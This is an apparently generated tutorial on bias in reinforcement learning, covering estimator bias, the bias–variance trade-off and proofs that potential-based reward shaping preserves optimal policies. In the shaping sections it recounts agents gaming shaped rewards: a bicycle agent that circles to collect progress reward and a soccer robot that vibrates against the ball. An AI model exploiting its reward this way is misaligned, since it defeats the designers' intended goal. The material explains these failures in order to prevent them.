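# Biased and unbiased learning in reinforcement learning: definitions, proofs of invariance and diagnostic tests

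## What biased and unbiased mean when an agent is trained

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designers state the goal as a number for the agent to maximise, but they seldom train on that number alone. They add extra rewards to speed up learning, approximate quantities that nobody can compute exactly, and make many small choices when writing the code. Any of this can leave the agent maximising something other than the stated goal, and researchers then call the learning biased. They use the word for at least three different situations, so a method that is unbiased in one sense may be heavily biased in another.

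### The learning problem

Theorists model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. Each transition carries a reward. The task reward, R(s,a,s'), is the original reward, before anyone adds anything to it, and defines what the agent is supposed to achieve. A policy, pi, gives the probability of each action in each state.

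The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount: a factor gamma below 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with gamma = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35. The target objective is the expected return under the task reward,

J(pi) = E[ r₀ + gamma r₁ + gamma² r₂ + … ],

where the average runs over everything that chance decides. A policy that maximises J is optimal, and the regret of any other policy is the amount by which its J falls short.

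*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of three more quantities that recur throughout the subject. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average action in that state.

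Training changes the policy a little at a time. The agent acts, records what happened, estimates how to move the policy's parameters (typically the weights of a neural network) so that J rises fastest, takes a small step that way, and starts again. The direction of fastest rise is the policy gradient. In the form that Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it reads

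grad J = E[ A(s,a) · grad log pi(a|s) ],

where each visit to a state counts for less the later it comes. Put plainly, the agent should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has the true advantages, so every working algorithm puts an estimate in their place.

A problem with one state and two actions can show most of what can go wrong. Action X gives an average reward of 1.0, action Y gives 0.8, and the episode ends after one action. A policy that picks X with probability p has expected return J = 0.8 + 0.2p. The slope of J in p is 0.2 everywhere, so always choosing X is optimal, and always choosing Y has a regret of 0.2.

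### Three things people call bias

Noise alone is not bias, because more experience averages it out. Suppose X gives a reward of either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and Y gives either 0.3 or 1.3. After one try of each, Y looks better a quarter of the time. After a hundred tries of each, the difference between the two averages is distributed around the true gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so Y looks better in roughly one case in 400.

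Estimator bias is the difference between the average value of an estimate and the true quantity. Suppose the agent relies on a critic, a learned estimate of future return, and the critic values Y at 1.1 on average. The estimated slope is then 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, while the true slope is +0.2. Training therefore moves towards Y, and more samples make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Whether this bias does harm depends on its size and which actions it affects. If the critic overrates Y by only 0.1, the slope shrinks to +0.1 and training still ends at X. If it overrates both actions by 0.3, the slope is still correct because it depends only on the difference between their values.

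When an episode has several steps, a systematic error can also come from the weighting of states. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two states and two actions, "go" and "stop". The agent earns 1 only if it goes in the first state and stops in the second. In the simplest version, the network cannot tell the states apart and must use the same probability p of going in both, so the discounted return is gamma · p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Most published code counts every visit to a state at full weight, while J discounts the later visits. The average update then vanishes at p = gamma/(1 + gamma), and training settles there. The share of the best return that survives is 4·gamma/(1 + gamma)², which is 89 per cent at gamma = 0.5 and 99.7 per cent at gamma = 0.9, although Pan and colleagues,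 who derive this formula, call the outcome highly suboptimal. The error is permanent, but in this example it loses very little return at the discount factors most people use. It mattered more in their simulated control tasks, where the plain biased gradient did much worse than the unbiased one. A small learning rate, an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, or a penalty on large changes of policy largely restored performance, which may be why the faulty weighting went unnoticed for so long.

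Changing the objective can make an agent learn the wrong behaviour even when its estimates are perfect. If the agent receives a permanent bonus of 0.3 whenever it picks Y, the training reward for Y becomes 1.1, and an agent that learns flawlessly will always choose Y. Its task return is 0.8, but the training log shows 1.1, which is more than an agent that had learned the right behaviour would score. In the best-known case, a bicycle simulation that Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998, the agent was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly (recounted in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). Extra rewards that designers add to the task reward to speed up learning are called shaping rewards.

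In the toy problem, the faulty critic and the permanent bonus both put Y at 1.1, so they produce identical updates and an engineer cannot tell them apart from the updates alone. They need different remedies, because a better critic or longer samples will remove the estimator bias but will not affect the bonus.

The third use of the word covers temporary guidance, which pushes early behaviour in some direction and then fades. If the bonus on Y starts at 0.3 and shrinks by one per cent with every update, Y stays ahead for the first 41 updates. After that the bonus is worth less than 0.2, X leads, and training moves towards the policy it would have reached without any bonus. The method in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) also fades out its guidance, but the advice never enters the reward. Instead, the agent learns a separate value function for the advice, adds it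 with a weight when choosing actions, and lowers the weight to zero before learning ends. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed decay schedule wastes samples when the advice is bad and may drop good advice too early.

Bahrpeyma therefore puts recovery in the limit in a separate class from exact preservation. The distinction matters in practice because a guarantee in the limit applies only if training goes on long enough and the agent keeps trying every action. If the agent in the toy problem has almost stopped choosing X by the time the bonus fades, it may collect no evidence that X is better, in which case the temporary bonus will have determined the outcome.

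### Degrees of "unchanged"

The claim that an extra reward leaves the task unchanged can take several forms, some stronger than others. Two actions are too few to distinguish them, so we add a third, Z, with a reward of 0.5.

The weakest claim is that the set of optimal policies stays the same. A bonus of 0.4 on Z satisfies it, because Z then gives 0.9 and X is still best. Skalse and colleagues show that a change of reward has this property in a given environment exactly when each state can be assigned a number that meets the following condition. Under the new reward, an action's expected reward plus the discounted number of the next state must equal the current state's number if the action was optimal before, and must be less than it otherwise. This leaves a lot of freedom in how inferior actions are rewarded, which can do harm only if the agent fails to reach the optimum. An agent that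 never discovers X will now prefer Z to Y, and get 0.5 under the original reward instead of 0.8. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, since practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best one.

Keeping all policies in order is much more demanding than keeping the actions in order, because some policies choose actions at random. If Y gets a bonus of 0.1, the three actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, so their order is unchanged. But consider a policy that picks X 70 per cent of the time and Z otherwise, which earns 0.85 under both rewards. It beats the policy "always Y" under the task reward, where Y earns 0.8, and loses to it under the new reward, where Y earns 0.9. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem that two rewards order all policies alike only if one can turn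 the first into the second by a combination of three operations: multiplying by a positive constant, moving reward among the possible next states of an action without changing its average, and potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward is a discounted difference between numbers assigned to the current and next states.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. It proves that, on the set of all stationary policies, this condition is as strict as requiring both rewards to order the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial, meaning that it rates every policy the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and corrects a companion result for finite sets of policies, where, barring a degenerate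 case, there is always a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the true one without being equivalent to it. The bonus of 0.1 on Y illustrates both results, since it does no harm among the three pure choices but fails once mixtures are allowed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard met only by rescaled copies of the true reward is too strict to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones, and that seems right for everyday engineering.

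The two weakest claims coincide when the extra reward must be safe whatever the task reward is. A bonus of 0.15 on Y is safe here because X leads by 0.2, but it would reverse the best choice in a task where X led by 0.1. To be safe for every task reward in this one-state problem, the extra reward must be the same for every action, which also preserves the order of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the general version for problems with many states, on the condition that the agent could in principle control which of the possible next states it reaches.

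Requiring equal advantages is stricter still, because it rules out rescaling. Doubling every reward preserves the order of policies but doubles every advantage. For an agent that only maximizes reward, this changes only the size of its update steps. Many algorithms also reward randomness in the policy, and for them the scale of the rewards determines how much randomness remains. If the only actions are X and Y, and the policy weights each by the exponential of five times its reward, the agent picks X 73 per cent of the time before doubling and 88 per cent after. Potential-based shaping leaves advantages unchanged because it lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount in each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the corollary that every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

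The strictest requirement concerns the expected gradient, which is the average of the updates the algorithm actually computes. Two rewards with equal advantages have equal exact gradients, because the reward enters the formula only through the advantage A. But working code uses estimates. Tucker and colleagues describe a common estimator that adds up k steps of observed reward and uses a critic to estimate the rest. Its average is correct only if the critic is exact, so two rewards with identical advantages can produce different average updates in the same program. A proof that the expected gradient is unchanged must therefore cover the algorithm as well as the reward.

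### Why unbiased does not mean better

An unbiased estimate may still be far from the truth every single time. What matters for one update is the typical size of the error, and statisticians usually measure it by the mean squared error, which splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Each error is the estimate's deviation from its average plus that average's deviation from the true value. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the identity, because the cross term averages to zero.

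The true value of Y is 0.8. A single observed payoff, either 0.3 or 1.3, is an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.25, so its mean squared error is also 0.25. Suppose a critic's estimate averages 0.9 with a variance of 0.04. Its mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, a fifth as large. Averaging n independent readings divides each variance by n but does not change the bias, so the errors become 0.25/n for the payoff and 0.01 + 0.04/n for the critic. The critic has the lower error up to n = 20, the two are equal at n = 21, and the payoff has the lower error for larger n. Which estimate an engineer should use therefore depends on the amount of data per update.

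Real systems show the same trade-off. Tucker and colleagues found that the published code for Q-Prop, an algorithm whose paper presents it as unbiased, rescaled one term of the gradient estimate but not the matching correction term, which made the estimate biased. They fixed the error and compared both versions with TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, using ten random seeds. On two simulated body-control tasks, the biased version beat the corrected one, which did no better than TRPO, so the advertised gain had come from the bias. On a simple balancing task, the three performed about the same. These results don't show that bias helps in general, since a biased variant of another algorithm in the same study did best on one of the control tasks but was unstable on the other. Tucker and colleagues also report that in off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data collected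 by another policy, practitioners have long found strict unbiasedness too limiting and instead minimise the mean squared error of a mixture of estimators.

Two gradient estimates with the same mean and variance can still lead an agent to different actions, because the agent chooses its own data and an unlucky update makes the same mistake more likely at the next draw. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) study this effect in *Beyond variance reduction* by changing the baseline, a quantity subtracted from the return that leaves the expected gradient unchanged. They first took two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline to −1. A reward of 0 then counts as +1, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more probable. In batches of 100 runs, between 5 and 22 per cent ended up at the action with reward 0, with more failures at larger step sizes. In a second experiment, with rewards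 of 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that give the same expected gradient and the same variance. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower baseline settled on the action with reward 0.7. They also prove that the baseline with the least variance can lead to a worse action with positive probability where a noisier baseline reaches the best one with certainty.

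These proofs apply to the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps after a rare action. Chung and colleagues give a more reassuring convergence result for the plain version with two actions. For the natural variant, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that subtracting the value function is enough to guarantee convergence to a global optimum, and attributes this more to weaker commitment to the sampled action than to lower variance. Still, the experiments show that updates can be correct on average without ensuring that the agent learns the right policy.

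### Biased with respect to what?

An estimate of 1.1 for action Y is biased by 0.3 if the reference is the task reward, but unbiased if the reference includes the bonus. The statement "this method is unbiased" is therefore incomplete without the quantity being estimated. For example, counting late visits at full weight is biased for the discounted return. Tucker and colleagues remark that it fits the aim of maximising average reward per step more closely, but Nota and Thomas proved in 2020 that the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective.

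When there is a task reward R, it serves as the explicit reference for judging bias. In the classical arrangement, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the designer trains the agent on R plus an extra term F and judges the result by R alone. Whether F changes the optimal policies is then a mathematical question that a proof can settle. The proof holds only relative to R, so R may still be a poor description of what people wanted.

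When the reward comes from human judgement, people usually compare pairs of outputs or behaviours, and engineers train a reward model to predict their choices. This model replaces the task reward, so there is no separate R to compare it with. Bahrpeyma concludes that preservation of the original task is undefined here unless somebody explicitly links the reward model to that task. One can prove that an extra term leaves the reward model's optimum unchanged, but the proof does not cover what the people making the comparisons valued.

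Skalse and colleagues work out how much the comparisons could reveal about the reward if data were unlimited. If people err exactly as the usual model assumes, getting close calls wrong more often than clear ones, comparisons of whole episodes determine the reward up to changes that add the same constant to every return, and up to the rewards of transitions that can never occur. Neither ambiguity affects the optimal policy in that environment. People who never erred would reveal less. Their choices would show that X beats Y and Y beats Z, but not whether a sure Y beats a 70–30 gamble between X and Z, which the agent needs to know when outcomes are random. Both results assume that people's choices fit the model, which Skalse and colleagues themselves consider unlikely to hold perfectly.

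Finite data causes a more immediate problem. Suppose the reward model is exact on X and Y but rates Z at 1.2 instead of 0.5, and Z makes up one per cent of the comparison data. The mean squared error on that data is about 0.005, which looks excellent. Yet an agent that maximises the model's output always picks Z, and its regret is 0.5, the largest possible. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, and trace it mainly to the shift in distribution during optimisation. The policy that the model scores higher visits cases the data left out. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes how the true objective often falls in such training once the optimisation of an imperfect proxy passes a critical point. Nobody can compute that point exactly without the true objective. Researchers therefore have to estimate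 how far a learned reward is from the target, using fresh human judgements or some other outside measure, and the estimate will have its own bias and variance.

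## Why potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same

When a task has an explicit reward, adding a potential-based shaping reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof became well known in 1999, after several teams had seen their agents learn the wrong behaviour from shaping rewards.

### Rewards for going round in circles

The circling bicycle comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. It received a reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

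Teachers often pair the bicycle example with a soccer robot. Its designers wanted it to score goals but added a reward for touching the ball, so it learned to vibrate against the ball, touching it continually without trying to score.

Another soccer project kept such rewards under control by limiting their total. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) evolved a team of simulated players by genetic programming, which selects, mutates and recombines whole programs. Nearing the ball could change a game's score by less than a thousandth of a point and kicking it by less than a hundredth, while the difference between a win and a loss was 30 points. Once a team could score goals, the minor terms had no appreciable effect. The total must be capped because even a tiny reward per touch adds up if a player can touch the ball without limit. Unlike potential-based shaping, such caps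 require the designer to know roughly how much the real goal is worth compared with everything else.

A three-state loop shows how shaping can change the best policy and how potential-based shaping prevents this. From A the agent can only move to B, and from B only to C. At C it can either return to A or move to the goal, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. All other transitions give 0, and gamma is 0.9. Starting from A, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, while looping forever has a return of 0.

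Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for moving from A to B and 1 for moving from B to C. Each lap gives a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the next lap starts three steps later, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729. Looping forever has a return of 1.9/(1 − 0.729) = 7.01, while going to the goal has a return of 1.9 + 4.05 = 5.95, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

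The agent profits because it is paid for moving forward and gives nothing back when it returns to A. A potential function, Phi, makes it give the payment back. Let Phi be 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the goal, and let every step carry the shaping reward

F(s,s') = gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s).

The agent now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for moving from A to B, and 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for moving from B to C. Leaving C subtracts 2 from the reward, whichever way the agent goes.

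| | Task reward | With +1 bonuses | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C to goal | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Return from A, looping forever | 0 | 7.01 | 0 |
| Return from A, straight to goal | 4.05 | 5.95 | 4.05 |

The agent still gets encouragement on the way to C, but the two returns are exactly what they were before shaping.

### The theorem and its proof

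Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping gives policy invariance for any potential function Phi. In the usual setting, with gamma below 1 and Phi bounded, this means that a policy is optimal for the task reward plus the shaping reward F exactly when it is optimal for the task reward alone. The result holds for every task reward and all transition probabilities.

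The proof needs only addition. Take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[gamma Phi(s₁) − Phi(s₀)] + gamma [gamma Phi(s₂) − Phi(s₁)] + gamma² [gamma Phi(s₃) − Phi(s₂)] + …

The term gamma Phi(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later potential except the last. After T steps the sum is

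gamma^T Phi(s_T) − Phi(s₀).

If the episode never ends, gamma^T shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If the episode ends at the goal, the first term is zero because Phi is zero there by convention, which matters a good deal in episodic tasks. In both cases, the shaping rewards add up to −Phi(s₀).

The agent's actions cannot change this total. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return from a given start state by the same constant, so the policies keep their order. In the example, the constant is 0 when the agent starts at A, because Phi(A) = 0. If the agent starts at B, where the potential is 1, the return from looping falls from 0 to −1 and the return from going to the goal falls from 4.5 to 3.5.

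A loop can earn shaping reward, but never more than the alternatives. Bahrpeyma points out that the result is sometimes stated too strongly, as "a loop earns no shaping reward". If the potentials are −2 at A, −1 at B, and 0 at both C and the goal, a lap from A earns 0.54, and an agent that loops forever collects 2 in total. An agent that goes straight to the goal also collects exactly 2, from its first two steps.

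The same shift appears in the value of each single action. Write Q* for Q under an optimal policy. Its values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + gamma max Q*(s',a') ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a'. Klassen's slides on the 1999 paper derive the shift by subtracting Phi(s) from both sides and then adding and subtracting gamma Phi(s') inside the average. Because Phi(s') does not depend on a', the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

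Q*(s,a) − Phi(s) = E[ R(s,a,s') + gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s) + gamma max ( Q*(s',a') − Phi(s') ) ].

The right-hand side now contains the shaped reward, R + F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and Q* − Phi solves it. For gamma below 1 this solution is unique, so shaping lowers Q*(s,a) by exactly Phi(s). Replacing the maximum with an average over a policy's own choices and following the same steps gives the same shift for that policy, whether or not it is optimal.

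V(s) falls by Phi(s) as well, so advantages do not change. At C, leaving for the goal is worth 5 under the task reward, and going back to A is worth 0.9 × 4.05 = 3.645. Shaping lowers both by 2, to 3 and 1.645. Going back is worse by 1.355 with or without shaping.

Potential-based shaping also leaves each policy's regret unchanged, so a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best under the shaped reward falls 0.3 short under the task reward. In practice, this may be the more useful half of the theorem, since training often stops before the agent reaches an optimal policy.

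*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar invariance theorem in 1975, under the name "transformation method". It also credits Porteus with changes to the transition probabilities that keep the optimal policy. The notes prove the finite case by working backwards from the last step, showing that if the potential shifts all values at one step, it shifts those at the step before by the same rule. Ng and colleagues added the converse, which gives the conditions under which only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to keep the optimal policy.

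Because every potential is safe in this sense, the designer can choose one that makes learning fast. Klassen notes that the optimal value function V* would be ideal. In the example, V* is 4.05 at A, 4.5 at B and 5 at C. With these potentials, every shaped reward on the way to the goal is zero, and going back from C to A gives a shaped reward of −1.355, which is that action's advantage, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act optimally.

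Designers don't know V* before training, so they guess at it. For a grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes as intended with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal in grid steps, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. For a harder grid, on which the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags already collected, which requires the state to record them. A distance-based potential would also have fixed the bicycle example, because riding away from the goal would have lost about as much reward as riding towards it gained.

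### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any additive reward that is not potential-based can lead to a suboptimal policy. Jenner and colleagues prove this converse by constructing environments in which such a reward must do so.

Suppose that F is safe for every task reward and all transition probabilities. Then it must be safe when the task reward is zero everywhere. In that case all policies are optimal because they are equally good, and they must all remain optimal when F is the only reward.

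The shaping reward F cannot depend on the action if it must keep the best policy the same in every environment. If F gave a larger reward for reaching s' by action a than by action b, one could build an environment in which both actions lead to s' with certainty. With F added, a policy that chose b would earn less than one that chose a, so it would no longer be optimal.

The demand that all policies be optimal also means that the discounted total of F from a given state cannot depend on the path taken. If two infinite paths from the same state had different totals, we could build an environment in which the agent can choose either path. (If the paths leave some state by the same action but for different next states, we can give one of them another action. This does not change the totals, because F does not depend on actions.) Following the path with the smaller total would then be suboptimal,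 which contradicts the demand.

Every path from a state s must therefore have the same total. Call this total −Phi(s). It consists of the reward for the first step plus gamma times the total from the next state, so

−Phi(s) = F(s,s') − gamma Phi(s'),

and rearranging gives F(s,s') = gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s). The reward was potential-based all along.

The +1 bonuses fail this test. Starting from A, they add up to 7.01 on the endless loop but 1.9 on the path to the goal, so no potential function can produce them.

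The converse means only that no other form of shaping is safe for all transition dynamics. Bahrpeyma notes that some people misread it as meaning that all useful shaping must be potential-based. For example, the +1 bonuses do no harm if the reward for reaching the goal is 7 instead of 5. Going straight to the goal is then worth 1.9 + 5.67 = 7.57, which is more than the 7.01 from looping. The agent does better by looping only when the goal reward is less than 6.31.

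Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge of how an environment behaves often does not give a designer any other safe way to add shaping rewards. The 1999 proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about the environment, so any action might move the agent from any state to any other in one step. Designers usually know more than this. Someone who trains an agent on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the agent cannot jump across the map. Even with such knowledge, potential-based shaping remains the only additive form that is safe for every task reward, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

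### More freedom in one known environment

The picture changes when both the task reward and the transition probabilities are fixed. The condition that Skalse and colleagues give for keeping the set of optimal policies then applies. In symbols, the new reward R₂ must allow some function Psi of the state such that

E[ R₂(s,a,s') + gamma Psi(s') ] ≤ Psi(s) for all s and a,

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. Psi is then the optimal value function of the new problem.

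In the three-state loop only one action is inferior, the return from C to A, so the condition comes down to a single inequality. Going back, walking round once more and then leaving must pay less than leaving at once. Suppose the designer keeps both +1 bonuses and the 5 at the goal, and gives a reward w for the return step. Then the requirement is

w + 0.9 × 5.95 < 5,

or w < −0.355. A charge of 0.36 for going back is enough. The designer could also charge nothing and shrink the two bonuses instead, since anything below 0.79 each is harmless. Potential-based shaping keeps the advantage of the return step at −1.355, whereas here it only has to stay below zero.

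Bonuses that preserve the best policy in one environment may no longer do so after the environment changes. If both bonuses are 0.7, looping forever from C is worth 4.42 and leaving is worth 5, so the agent leaves. If the exit then starts to fail one time in five, ending the episode with no reward, leaving is worth 4 on average and the agent goes back to looping, even though the rewards are unchanged. Under the task reward alone, leaving would still be best by a wide margin, and adding the potential from the table would keep that margin the same.

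Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result about moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average. This is harmless in a fixed environment. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a bonus of 1 in one state and a penalty of 1 in the other cancel out. But if the probability of reaching the bonus state rises to 70 per cent, the action's average reward increases by 0.4. For each action whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, such changes can give the reward any average in the second environment while leaving its average in the first unchanged. Redistributing reward in this way may therefore be harmless in a simulator but make the reward meaningless on the real machine.

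A second reason to prefer potentials, even when the environment is fixed, is that some agents don't always choose the best action. A Boltzmann-rational policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its optimal advantage. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only changes that preserve such a policy are potential-based shaping and moving reward between next states, alone or combined. With the constant set to 1, the agent at C leaves for the goal about 80 per cent of the time under the task reward. Bonuses of 0.7 don't change the optimal policy, but they reduce the advantage of leaving over going back from 1.355 to 0.158, so the agent leaves only 54 per cent of the time.

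### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best, but it can affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for one family of algorithms, an agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards learns exactly like an agent that receives no shaping rewards but starts with different initial Q-values.

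The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a). After each step, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus gamma times the highest estimate in the next state. The error is the target minus the current entry. The proof compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same sequence of experiences. The first starts with all estimates at zero and gets the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The second starts with Q(s,a) = Phi(s) and gets only the task reward.

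Suppose the two agents' estimates have changed by the same amounts so far, so the twin's estimates for any state s are still higher by Phi(s). The first agent's error includes the shaping reward, gamma Phi(s') − Phi(s). The twin gets no shaping reward, but its best estimate for the next state is higher by Phi(s'), which adds gamma Phi(s') to its error, and its current estimate is higher by Phi(s), which subtracts Phi(s). The two errors are therefore equal, so both agents' estimates change by the same amount again and, by induction, at every later step.

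The first step of the example, from A to B, shows this. The shaped agent's error is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.9, and its twin's error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

For the two agents to behave alike, they must also choose actions alike. Their estimates in a state differ by Phi(s) for every action, so any selection rule that uses only the differences between estimates will give both the same probabilities. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include:

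- the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate;
- the epsilon-greedy rule, which usually does the same but picks a random action with a small probability epsilon;
- the Boltzmann or softmax rule, which weights actions by the exponential of their estimates.

The result does not cover rules that depend on more than the differences between Q-values. If an agent chose actions in proportion to their Q-values, then after both tables had converged, the twin at C would have values of 5 for leaving and 3.645 for the other action, and would leave 58 per cent of the time. The shaped agent would have values of 3 and 1.645, and would leave 65 per cent of the time.

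Starting values matter because they decide what the agent tries first. Suppose a greedy agent starts its estimates at zero, moves each estimate halfway to its target, and happens to go back to A on its first visit to C. With the +1 bonuses, the estimate for going back rises to 0.225 while the estimate for leaving is still 0, so the agent goes back on every later visit and never discovers the goal. With the potential from the table, the estimate for going back falls to −0.80, so the agent leaves on its next visit and finds the reward of 5.

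A badly chosen potential can also slow learning down. Wiewiora draws on earlier work on goal-directed tasks, in which an agent must find the goal by chance before it can learn how to reach it. If the initial value estimates are below the optimal values, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial estimates in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. The same applies to shaping, because a potential acts as a set of initial estimates. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find that policy.

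For an agent with a small table, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping rewards and writing the potential into the table at the start. The equivalence extends to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that uses the action actually taken next instead of the best one, and to versions of these algorithms that spread each update over recently visited states. Shaping may still be useful in continuous state spaces, because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's representation could not express. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks. Updating a network for one state also changes its estimates for others, while the proof relies on separate entries that change one at a time.

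## Conditions under which the shaping guarantee fails

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy because the potential added to the agent's reward when it enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. This cancellation fails if the episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, or if the state's potential changes between entry and exit. Even when the terms cancel exactly, the guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, and shaping can still cause a training run to fail.

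### What is left over when an episode ends

Over an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to gamma^T Phi(s_T) − Phi(s₀). Only the first term depends on the agent's actions, which determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change the best policy, and that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends prevents this.

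In the three-state loop, the agent moves from A to B to C, then either returns to A or leaves for the goal with a reward of 5. A second exit can be added directly from A, with a reward of 3. With gamma = 0.9, the goal is still better starting from A, with a return of 4.05 against 3. If the designer gives both exits a potential of 7 and leaves A at 0, both returns rise, but by different amounts. The goal takes three steps to reach, so its return rises by 0.9³ × 7 = 5.10, to 9.15. The side exit takes one step, so its return rises by 0.9 × 7 = 6.30, to 9.30. The best policy now takes the side exit, as it does for any shared potential above about 6.1.

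Equal potentials do harm here only because discounting favours the earlier exit. Grześ shows that, without discounting, a potential shared by all goals adds the same constant to every return in tasks where every policy eventually reaches some goal. Unequal potentials can do harm with or without discounting. In Grześ's example, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever gamma is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

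The potential must be zero at the exit. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but that only moves the leftover back by one step, to the state before the exit. If C had a potential of −2, for instance, the return from going to the goal would fall by 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, to 2.43, and the side exit would be better, with a return of 3.

Adding a constant to every reward breaks the same rule in a less obvious way. A bonus of 1 per step is potential-based shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere, including at the exits, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Looping forever then has a return of 10, while going to the goal returns 4.05 from the task plus 2.71 from the bonuses, or 6.76, so the best policy never leaves. If the exits had a potential of zero, the final step would carry a bonus of 10 instead of 1. The returns would then be 14.05 for the goal, 13 for the side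 exit and 10 for looping, each exactly 10 more than under the task reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work on constant reward shifts left out the condition that exits must have zero potential.

Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ counts the state where the episode stops as terminal, so that state's potential must be zero in that episode, although it keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue. A program that computes the potential from the state alone cannot make this distinction. Learned potentials also need an explicit rule that sets them to zero at terminal states because, as Bahrpeyma notes, the learning process does not do this by itself.

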